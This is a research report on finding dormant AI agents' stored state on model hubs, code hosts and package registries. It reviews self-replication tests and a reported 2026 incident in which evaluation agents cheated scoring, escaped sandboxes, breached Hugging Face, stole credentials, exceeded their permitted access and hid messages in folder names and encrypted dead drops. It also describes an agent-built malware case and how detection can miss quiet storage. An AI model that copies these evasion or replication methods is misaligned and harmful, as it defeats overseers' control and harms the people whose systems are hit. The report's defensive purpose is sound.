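# Finding AI Agent State on Public Model Hubs, Code Hosts and Package Registries

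## What a dormant AI agent would need to store, and why public platforms could hold it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can run commands, read and write files, use websites and work through a task over many steps. If the computer running it stops, the agent stops, and it can resume only if the files it needs survive somewhere. Those files, together with the keys and passwords for outside services, make up the agent state. An agent is dormant while its state exists but no copy of it is running. Reactivation means restarting the agent from that state.

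An AI agent's state could be stored on a private disk or on a public platform. Model hubs such as Hugging Face and ModelScope host models and datasets, code hosts such as GitHub host version-controlled code, and package registries such as PyPI and npm host components that other software installs automatically. All of them accept files from almost anyone who opens an account, usually for free. An agent's few files would sit among millions of legitimate uploads. Anyone searching for them needs to know what they would look like and how strongly an empty search result suggests that they aren't there.

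### The parts of an agent

| Part | What it is | Can the agent get it again after losing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numerical parameters of a trained model, in files from a few hundred megabytes to about a terabyte | Yes, if the developer has published them. A closed model's weights stay with its company, which sells access instead |
| Adapter | A small file of extra parameters that changes a base model's behaviour and is useless without that base model | Only if someone has published it |
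| Scaffold | The code, prompts, tool definitions and settings that turn a model into an agent | The general code, usually. Its own prompts and settings, no |
| Memory | Notes, logs and task lists from earlier sessions | No |
| Credentials | Passwords, access keys and payment details | Not the same ones, though it might open new accounts |

Researchers who study self-replication use a shorter list. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights, the prompt and the "harness", its word for the scaffold's code. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists weights, application code and the runtime environment, meaning the installed software the model needs to run. Both lists omit memory and credentials because the researchers were testing only for a working copy. To resume where it left off, an agent also needs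 its memory, as well as credentials for any outside services it uses.

The parts that an agent cannot fetch again can be very small. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that spread quickly in early 2026, keeps an agent's identity in plain text files. One of them describes the agent's personality, values and way of communicating, and the agent reads it at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* estimates that the files that make one such agent unique total about 50 kilobytes. Everything else comes from OpenClaw's public repository or any of its forks (copies under other accounts), which numbered about 51,000 when the post appeared.

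An agent may not even need to store its weights. In most of the successful runs that Air and colleagues recorded, the agent copied about 119 gigabytes of weights from one machine to the next. In a smaller number, it noticed that the same model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. An agent built on an unmodified open model can therefore rely on the developer's repository for its largest component, and a search for suspicious weight files would find nothing because the agent never uploaded any. If an agent depends on privately altered weights or a private adapter, someone does have to store those files.

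### How files reach a public platform

On a model hub, the uploader registers an account and creates an access token, a secret string that lets a program act on the account's behalf. The uploader then creates a repository, a folder with a recorded history, and adds files to it. Each change is recorded as a commit with a time, an author name and a short message. Other people can download the contents of a public repository, usually without an account.

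A code host works in much the same way. It also lets the owner mark a version as a release and attach finished files to it, so a search that reads only the code can miss those files. Package registries have no such running history. The uploader publishes each numbered version of a package as an archive file, and installation tools fetch it by name. Software that lists the package as a dependency will download it without anyone opening the package's web page.

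Once a token exists, a program can do all of this without a person. Registering an account is harder for an unattended agent because platforms require checks such as email confirmation or a second login factor. Every step leaves records. Outsiders can see account names, commit times, file sizes and often download counts, and the platform's staff can also see network addresses and token use. Some uploads also carry provenance metadata, which records who made a file, from what, when and how. Often this is only what the uploader typed in, but sometimes a cryptographic signature backs it.

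### From stored files to a running agent

The worry about dormant agents depends on a chain of events. Someone or something stores an agent's state, and the last running copy stops. Later, a trigger restarts the agent on a computer powerful enough to run it.

A file in a repository cannot start itself. The trigger has to come from elsewhere: a scheduled job on another machine, a person who downloads and runs the files, or a second agent that periodically checks the repository. In the last case, the repository serves as a dead drop, a public place where one process leaves data for another to collect without direct contact.

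The computing power needed for a restart depends on the kind of agent. An agent that buys access to a company's model can run on a cheap server if it has a valid key and a way to pay, but one that runs its own weights needs specialised processors. Air and colleagues priced the two H100 chips for their largest model at $5 to $8 an hour, and the single A100 for the smaller ones at $1 to $2.

Having the files in place is also not enough to produce a working agent. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 did not refuse the task in 37 runs. It got the weights onto the target machine in 32 of those runs, started the software that serves the model in 26, and ended with a model that answered requests in only 6.

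A public platform used as storage supplies only the stored state, not any later step in the chain. Some platforms also run code for their users. Hugging Face's "Spaces" host small applications, and *personality self replicators* lists them among the free services on which a lightweight agent could run. Code hosts offer scheduled jobs. An investigator should examine these services separately, because an agent that runs on them is active and leaves the records of an active program.

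An empty search of a hub does not rule out a dormant agent, because the state may be on a rented server or a compromised machine, and 50 kilobytes of text will fit into nearly any online service that stores text. A search that does find state still leaves open whether anything is in place to restart the agent.

### Where the concern comes from

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 for the abilities an agent would need to acquire resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new problems. In November 2024 it published a threat model of "rogue replication", in which the agents answer to no human or organisation. METR's first conclusion, according to Longterm Wiki's copy, was that no decisive barrier seemed to stop such agents from multiplying until they matched thousands or millions of human workers.

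METR had expected money and hardware to be the obstacles, but changed its mind about both. It calculated that agents with 5% of the market in business email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and argued that they could buy processors at retail or rent them through shell companies. These are estimates about a hypothetical population of agents, and METR was concerned with growth. An agent that only has to survive needs much less, because it needs no income while no copy of it is running.

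The idea soon entered policy. According to METR's post, 27 nations at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including autonomous replication, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested for it under their safety frameworks. Two of those companies have since given it less formal weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists autonomous replication among the thresholds for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that METR researchers assessed AI companies' systems in a 2026 pilot and did not think any of the models could hide the evidence of going rogue on a larger scale, but warned that this could change without stronger security and monitoring.

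### What the replication tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the first broad benchmark, RepliBench, in 2025. It splits self-replication into separate skills: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining weights, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it there. In early results, Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

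Later in 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked success rates over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access, the skills most closely related to long-term survival. AISI warned that success on these simplified tasks does not guarantee success in a real setting.

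RepliBench scores each skill separately. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps into a single run in which the agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install the model and scaffold there, and get an answer from the copy. Their headline percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. The last column below includes those runs.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
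|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

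The second column matters more than the press coverage suggested. Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and could not reach their own weights in this test. They installed Qwen, an openly published Chinese model, so the 81% measures skill at setting up another company's model on a hacked machine. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. One of them, started with a single prompt, copied itself from one machine to the next across four servers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

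The test conditions were easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no defensive layers, and login details where the agent could find them. The prompt named the target, which already had suitable processors. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main bottleneck for real replication. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist outside the project, comparing the test environments to "soft jelly". He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new host is conspicuous. That is a fair objection for an ordinary office network. It is weaker where people work with models for a living, because large transfers are routine there, and it hardly applies on a model hub.

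A larger gap for this report is that none of these tests includes a period in which the agent is not running. Air and colleagues end their test when the copy responds, and none of the skills AISI lists involves such a period. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes somewhat closer, with a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services, but the agent itself runs throughout. The published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent could store its state, stop completely and restart.

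They also provide little evidence about whether an agent would try. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, trained on documents describing its developer's plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests, copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. AISI reported in 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, but that finding can't be generalised to current agents. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a cyber test, run with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Unsanctioned action is a broader category than self-copying, but both cases weaken the assumption that agents stay within their assigned task.

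### Public platforms compared with other storage places

A rented server can store the agent's state, run the scheduled job that triggers a restart, and then run the agent, all out of public view. But the provider charges every month and deletes the contents when payments stop, so a server is a poor choice for a long dormancy unless somebody keeps paying, and payments leave a trail.

A compromised machine costs the intruder nothing and may have spare processors, but its owner can patch, wipe or replace it at any time. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is short for an agent that has to wait for months.

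Public platforms suit a dormant agent because storage is free within limits and a repository can stay online for years with no payment or attention from its owner. Mirrors, which are separately run copies of a hub, code host or registry, may keep the files even after the original is gone. The files would also blend in, since weight files are normal on a model hub and prompts and agent settings are normal on a code host. Presumably only a tiny share of repositories contain agent state, so even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. A dormant agent also gives off none of the signals of a running one. For example, *personality self replicators* recommends that hosting companies look for servers that make frequent calls to model providers, but this check would miss a stored file because it makes no calls.

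The same openness also has drawbacks for an agent. Platforms log uploads and scan many of them, and anyone can read a public file. Credentials are harder to store, because someone could steal a working key from a public repository, or a scanner might detect it and get it revoked. An agent would have to encrypt its keys, which can itself look odd, or keep them somewhere else. The platform's staff can also remove an account and everything in it with one decision, whereas a defender who wants to clear a private server must first find it.

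How attractive a public platform would be thus depends on what the agent has to store. An agent could conveniently keep 50 kilobytes of text in a great many places, and a search of the hubs covers only a small part of them. Large private weights are harder to place. Few services will host a hundred-gigabyte file for free, and a model hub is one of the few where such a file looks ordinary, so searching there is most useful when the agent depends on weights that nobody else has published.

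## What agents left on public platforms in 2026

In the best-documented case of AI agents storing files on a model hub, the agents uploaded tools, stolen data and passwords, and nobody has reported any weights among them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many agents had exercises that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat the scoring. They found one another, reached the internet through a flaw in OpenAI's systems and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for clues about the test.

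Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so it had to leave anything meant for other agents somewhere they could reach. The agents used four kinds of place.

| Place | Open to the public? | What the agents kept there | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal package registry | No | Notes, requests, tools and credentials | 20 April to 20 July, with a break in early July |
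| One customer's account at an artifact-hosting company | Yes | Server responses, credentials and attack files | 9 to 13 July |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | Yes | Instructions for hacked machines, results, copies of private data | 11 to 13 July |
| Paste sites, where anyone can post text | Yes | Results on their way back to the agents | July |

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident gives the fullest chronology. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how the incident is portrayed, but outsiders can check parts of the report. Hugging Face reconstructed the break-in from its own records, and HiddenLayer, a security company, collected some of the files.

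### Notes in OpenAI's package registry

OpenAI supplied its agents with software through a private package registry, run on JFrog's Artifactory, so that they would not contact PyPI and similar services directly. The agents shared one login that let them upload files as well as install packages, so they could leave files for one another without breaking into anything. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note in the registry: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

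Agents seem to have begun passing messages through shared systems without anyone planning it. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents had written notes into such systems, often as external memory or to test the system. Agents that found such notes sometimes concluded that other agents were present and that they could use the system to work together.

The first confirmed write to an outside platform followed on 26 May, during an unrelated research task. Agents found six Hugging Face tokens that their owners had exposed online, used one to add a file to a repository, and eleven minutes later sent a request to create a private dataset. Only the account's owner and Hugging Face's staff could have found anything in that dataset. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in.

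By early July, agents had gained administrator control of the registry, and their heavy use brought it down. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, kept a copy of its storage and had a replacement running the next day. Less than three days later, agents had set up a new message board on the replacement. This time they wrote their messages in folder names, so an investigator who read only file contents would have missed them.

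The agents that started the new board came from the research model, which had gone through training while the first board existed. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels. Plausibly, the rebuild removed the notes but not the model's habit of writing them, which was by then in its weights.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the July board for METR, with a contractor from Redwood Research. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

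The board also let one agent take over another's work. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same exercise as the board's founder. The founder gave the newcomer a dossier of its research so far, and the newcomer became its designated successor and went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Both agents were running during the handover, so it involved no dormancy.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The message total is more reliable than the breakdown by topic because it comes from a direct copy of the board. Some communication took place off the board, and their data missed a small part of it.

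All of this happened inside OpenAI's network, so even a perfect search of every public platform in June 2026 would have found none of the board's notes.

### Other people's accounts

When the agents stored data on outside services, they mostly used other people's accounts. On 9 July they found a login for an artifact-hosting service in a public archive of pasted text, and they made their first upload with it 45 minutes later. OpenAI identifies the service only as "Organization 1". The account belonged to a real customer, and the agents used it until 13 July to store credentials, server responses and files for their attacks. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service beyond this one account.

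On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. From the next day, agents used public Hugging Face datasets to leave instructions for the machines they had compromised and to collect the results. In one case, a separate evaluation run read four result files that another agent's program had uploaded. This was a dead drop in the strict sense, because that run never interacted with the compromised machines itself.

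Agents also stored copies of private data in the datasets. One run downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive of test material, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. A file that size does not stand out on a model hub, where many ordinary files are hundreds of times larger.

Outside researchers found agent output in a dataset belonging to an official Hugging Face account, according to their LessWrong post, *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*. They believe the agents wrote it with a stolen staff token. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. Both findings can be true if "tampering" means altering what users had already published, since the agents added their own files. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the disclosure that the agents had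 left nothing in public repositories.

### What HiddenLayer recovered

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) is the best source on the stored files. The company's threat monitoring identified two public repositories during the incident, both open to anonymous visitors. Its software listed their contents and commit histories and counted 544 objects, of which it retrieved 510 (94%). The web page for HiddenLayer's full report, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, gives a total of 547 objects, with the same 510 retrieved. HiddenLayer examined the files without running any of them.

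The uploads ran from about 17:02 UTC on 11 July to about 01:38 the next morning, or 8 hours and 36 minutes.

| Kind of material | What HiddenLayer found | Could it read the material? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Source code in dozens of separately named families, including four different systems for controlling compromised machines | Yes, in large part |
| Status messages | Regular signals from those machines, with command labels in plain language | Mostly, although one later tool encrypted these too |
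| Results of reconnaissance, and harvested secrets | Descriptions of Hugging Face's systems, keys and tokens | Often not, because the agents usually encrypted them |
| Copied files | Internal settings from Hugging Face, and records of an earlier AI agent's test | Yes, largely intact |

Despite the agents' encryption, much of what they uploaded was exposed. Most of the system names in HiddenLayer's report come from unencrypted status messages. Any visitor could also have collected a working key to an Amazon cloud account. Amazon issued the key at 18:01:45 on 11 July, an agent uploaded it two to three hours later, and it expired at 00:13 the next morning. A database password in the same repositories had no expiry date, so an agent that stayed dormant for months might still be able to use it, unless the owner had changed it. HiddenLayer reported all the credentials to the affected party.

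Hugging Face could read much more of the encrypted material than HiddenLayer, which had only the files. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of how it recovered about 17,600 actions. Its investigators used logs that the agents had left on an outside code sandbox, matched them with the platform's own records, and deciphered most of the encrypted files with the help of openly published AI models. What a search can recover therefore depends heavily on access to records that outsiders lack.

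The closest thing to stored agent memory is a set of five files from an earlier AI agent's security test. They contain the agent's private strategy notes, a raw transcript, a summary, an error log and feedback from the scoring program. Without context, a reader could easily mistake them for a dormant agent's memory. According to HiddenLayer, the July agents copied the set from Hugging Face's systems because it might help them pass their own test. HiddenLayer reports no agent that resumed work from the files.

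The agents seem to have used the repositories to store tools and results, but not to keep a shared record of what they had already done. HiddenLayer found that they had written the same login routine at least three times, and that they guessed file names one after another when a single directory listing would have shown them all. HiddenLayer suggests several possible causes, such as sandboxes that reset between runs or many copies of the model working in parallel, but says it cannot tell from the files which is right.

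HiddenLayer acknowledges the limits of its sample, which covers about 8% of a campaign that lasted some 108 hours, and only the activity in that window that passed through two repositories. That 8% is probably not typical, because noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of the recovered actions on 11 July, far more than on any other day. The files don't show the first steps of the break-in, but HiddenLayer warns that this doesn't mean they didn't happen. HiddenLayer is confident about where the files came from because it collected them itself, but the files alone cannot prove their origin. There were also other dead drops. HiddenLayer saw traces of four processes on one machine using different repositories, and the LessWrong researchers list several more.

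### The reuse of stored material on 19 July

The closest known case to reactivation from stored state happened inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in a new evaluation run found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the registry's cache that was readable without logging in. They used it to regain administrator access to the registry. The new agents ran on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's later model Astra. The earlier agents had stolen the registry's signing key on 13 July, so the material had probably been there for about six days.

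OpenAI notes that the agents did not need a program running on the registry to keep their access, because they could restore it from the stored material. A dormant agent would rely on stored files in the same way. A defender looking only for running programs would have found nothing wrong during those six days.

In other respects the event was far from a reactivation. OpenAI started the new run for its own purposes and supplied the computing power, so the stored files did not trigger it. The new agents used a different model and had their own exercise to solve, and OpenAI does not report that they used an earlier agent's memory or continued its task. Other agents could have been running throughout, so there may have been no quiet period. OpenAI also gives no evidence that the earlier agents left the material for a successor, and it could simply have been left over from their work.

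The stored copy of the signing key was dangerous because it still worked. If OpenAI had known of the theft and replaced the key, the copy would have been useless wherever it was stored.

Reuters has separately reported that an agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. But according to *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a post that quotes the story, the notes may have been ordinary records for later stages of the same task.

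### Who noticed, and what they removed

| Date | Who | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the first message board, and forbidden internet access | The board stayed in use |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | A network scan, which they traced to a test run that used the registry as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
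| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders | An unauthorised administrator account and unauthorised repositories, found after the registry failed | OpenAI rebuilt the registry, but senior incident staff did not grasp what the board meant |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | A pattern of linked alerts in its security records | It removed the intruder and published a disclosure |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual account activity around the registry | OpenAI began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later |
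| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials and the same outside storage account in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

None of these discoveries began with a search for agent files. Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the link between several alerts exposed the break-in. OpenAI's first clues were a network scan, an outage and odd account activity. HiddenLayer's monitoring is a partial exception because it picked out two repositories during the attack. HiddenLayer's post does not explain what drew attention to them, which is the detail another searcher would most want to know.

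The stored files were more useful later, when investigators were working out who was responsible. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, though it had already cancelled some as part of its own response. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's conference talk, that this was how OpenAI learned its own models were behind the attack.

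In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 registry repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. All of these were in OpenAI's internal systems, so the count of repositories excludes any that the agents used on Hugging Face. OpenAI also saved copies of the public files in the outside storage account and began removing the originals.

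By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that was still in light use. OpenAI had missed this copy for six days, even though it had made the model and was searching its own systems with full access to the records. Someone searching a public hub from outside has far less information.

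The clean-up on Hugging Face was also incomplete at first. The LessWrong researchers found leftover agent files, some of them through a separate repository that had captured them automatically. Some of the agents' stolen keys were still public, so the researchers stopped their investigation and worked with Hugging Face to get the keys removed.

### The ARTEX agent

A smaller case followed in November, this time with a person apparently directing the agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by JFrog's security researchers, who are confident that an agent called ARTEX built, uploaded and tested a set of malicious repositories. ARTEX is an AI system for offensive hacking, and in this case it ran on GPT-5.4 through a reseller. JFrog has not identified the person who directed it.

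On 24 November a new Hugging Face account published what appeared to be a small language model. The files contained a program that would steal credentials from anyone who loaded the model carelessly and save what it stole in a Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine it came from and sent out the agent's own API key, a database password and the agent's task list. The key and password are credentials and the task list is memory, both of which count as agent state, so some agent state ended up on a public hub by accident.

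Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake model with no weights in it. Hugging Face's checks gave no warning about that one. The company disabled all 13 repositories the same day. Two were the fake models, nine were malformed test uploads and two were meant for stolen data. JFrog found no data from any real victim.

ThreatRoundup's account is second-hand, but JFrog's central evidence is unusually direct because the leaked data included the agent's own key and task list. The case also shows how quickly a hub can act once someone identifies an account. It is less informative about quiet storage, because repositories that attack their visitors attract attention that a dormant agent would avoid.

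### Which parts of an agent turned up

| Part of the agent state | OpenAI's agents | The ARTEX agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None reported on any outside platform | None |
| Adapter | None reported | None reported |
| Scaffold | Tools and control programs in public repositories. No report of the agents' own prompts or settings | Leaked data identified the framework and the model |
| Memory | Notes on the internal board. In public, only an earlier agent's test records, copied as clues | A task list, leaked by accident |
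| Credentials | Many, some of them still valid when others found them | An API key and a database password, leaked by accident |

The two cases show that agents will store tools, notes, credentials and data publicly, and that other agents will find and use what they leave. No published account describes an agent that stored its weights on a public platform, or one that saved its state, arranged to start again later and then stopped completely.

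The absence of uploaded weights in these two cases is weak evidence about whether other agents upload them. An agent has a reason to upload weights only if it needs its own copy of weights that nobody has published. The July agents did not need a copy to keep working because OpenAI ran its models on its own computers, and ARTEX did not need one because it bought access to its model.

Similarly, there is no known example of a dormant agent, but we can't tell from this whether such agents are absent or have escaped notice. The July agents were trying to finish a test within a few days, and nothing in that task called for waiting. Both cases also came to light because the agents acted conspicuously, breaking into a company in one and publishing malware in the other. An agent that uploaded a few files from an ordinary account and then went quiet would not have been exposed in either way.

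## What is already on the hubs: counting unused, duplicate and abandoned repositories

By the end of July 2026, 85.6% of public models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report Hugging Face published that August. A stored agent that nobody had touched for months would therefore be among about two and a half million little-used models.

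### How many repositories there are

The Hugging Face totals below come from the same August report, as given in the Chinese news article *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026). GitHub's annual survey, *Octoverse* (2025), gives a total of 630 million repositories. The Japanese news article *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは* (@IT, 2025) splits that total into public and private repositories.

| Platform | What the count covers | Total | Date | Who counted |
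|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Public models | 2.96 million | End of July 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | Datasets | Over 1 million | End of July 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | Spaces | 1.44 million | End of July 2026 | Hugging Face |
| GitHub | Public repositories | 395 million | 31 August 2025 | GitHub |
| GitHub | Private repositories | 235 million | 31 August 2025 | GitHub |

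A searcher should take the number of PyPI and npm packages from each registry on the day of the search. PyPI shows a running total on its home page. One package can have hundreds of published versions, so there are far more versions to examine than packages.

The round numbers on Hugging Face's pages are less reliable than its dated reports. In July 2026, the *Hub documentation* listed 1.5 million datasets near the top of the page and "over 500k" further down. By December, it listed over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces. The dataset count probably fell because nobody had kept the page's figures consistent, rather than because half a million datasets disappeared.

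Any total also goes out of date quickly. Hugging Face had 555,755 model repositories on 18 March 2024, according to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), so the number has grown more than fivefold in under two and a half years. In the first seven months of 2026 it rose by about 2,500 a day. GitHub's total is older, and activity there has since increased sharply. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports 1.4 billion commits in April 2026 and 7.4 billion in September. GitHub attributes the increase to AI agents.

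Outsiders cannot search GitHub's private repositories, which make up 37% of the total. Hugging Face also has private repositories, and in May OpenAI's agents tried to create a private dataset there. Hugging Face now also offers "Storage Buckets", which hold files without keeping a history of changes, and a registry for container images, which package an application with everything it needs to run. Its totals cover only models, datasets and Spaces, so a search of all three would miss the buckets and container images.

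### How researchers chose what to count

Nobody outside Hugging Face is likely to read every file on the hub. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study of how to store language models more efficiently, puts the hub's language-model data at tens of thousands of terabytes. Researchers can instead list all the repositories and read only their descriptions, or download the files from a sample.

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg listed every public model on Hugging Face, 1.86 million in all. Hugging Face's API returns at most 1,000 models per list, so they wrote a program to work through one list after another. They needed many more requests to collect the model cards, the pages on which uploaders describe their models. The researchers used registered accounts and consulted Hugging Face staff. They also arranged the models into family trees, which can help trace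 where a model came from. Their work shows that an outsider can list a whole hub, but more than a third of the models public in July 2026 had appeared since their count.

The exploit study had to download files, so it covered only the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 models, or 0.7% of the hub. It claims 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error, but those figures would be valid only for a random sample. Its results cannot be extended to the less popular models, where a dormant agent's files would probably be.

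*ZipLLM* describes its 1,742 repositories as a random sample from Hugging Face, but the five model families it lists (563 Qwen2.5 models, 529 Mistral-7B, 480 Llama-3.1-8B, 91 Gemma-2-9B and 79 Llama-3.2-3B) add up to exactly 1,742. The sampling must have been done within those families, so the results describe popular language models and their variants. They cannot give the share of duplicates across the hub, which also hosts image, audio and robotics models.

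### Models that few people download

Hugging Face's August report found that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The other 98.5% shared the remaining 0.8%.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, uses two standard measures of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares, so it mainly reflects the largest ones. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one participant has nearly everything. It covers the whole distribution, which makes it more useful to someone searching for neglected files. From the August figures, the Gini coefficient for model repositories is at least 0.992 − 0.015 = 0.977. This is a minimum because the calculation leaves out the inequality of downloads within each of the two groups.

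The 85.6% figure for little-used models is less certain than it looks. In its spring report of 17 March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) said that "approximately half" of models had fewer than 200 downloads. The hub's growth cannot explain the difference. A model's lifetime downloads never fall, so only new uploads could have raised the share. If the earlier figure described a hub of 2 million models, about 1 million of them had fewer than 200 downloads. Even if none of the 960,000 models added by July had reached 200, the share would have been only 66%. Hugging Face probably counted differently the second time, or the earlier estimate was too low. The later figure is more precise and more recent, so it is the better one to use, but with some caution.

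Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the platform measures downloads by counting requests for designated files, such as a model's configuration file. This avoids counting a model several times when its weights are split into many parts. The count includes requests for a file's details alone, automated traffic, and repeat requests by the same user.

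Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate download counts for small models. One such model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or more than 7 million a day, but only 5,156 users had liked it. AI coding agents also fetch files from the hub directly.

The counter does not change when someone downloads a file that is not on the designated list, or when someone who already has a file passes it on privately or uploads it elsewhere. A count of zero therefore doesn't prove that nobody has a copy.

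Stored agent state could have a high or low download count. If nobody reads the files during the dormancy, the count may stay at zero. But if a second agent checks the repository every hour for new instructions and requests a designated file each time, it could push the count past 200 in nine days. A search limited to unpopular models would then exclude the repository.

Longpre and colleagues adjust for the popularity of old models by counting only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This suits their purpose of comparing different developers' influence over time. It would be a bad choice in a search for dormant agents, because it would exclude the downloads if someone suddenly began downloading a file that had sat untouched for two years.

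### Copies and conversions

Many repositories contain a slightly changed version of somebody else's model. One common change is quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it takes up less space and runs on cheaper hardware. Volunteers do most of this work. Hugging Face's August report counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format people often use to run models on their own computers, and Qwen's developers had published only 54 of them. The number of repositories declaring the GGUF library grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for Hugging Face's own Transformers library.

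The total number of derived models depends on the definition. Constellation Research (2026) quotes Hugging Face's figure of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 added each day. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, claims over 300,000, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026). Hugging Face's spring report counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Uploaders choose the tags, so a tag count also depends on their honesty and care.

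Exact copies are easier to identify. Hugging Face stores identical files only once, according to *ZipLLM*. It also splits files into chunks and recognises chunks it already has, even if the rest of the file is different. Its staff should therefore be able to calculate how much of the hub is exact duplicates. This method works much less well on quantised copies, because quantisation changes most of the numbers in the file.

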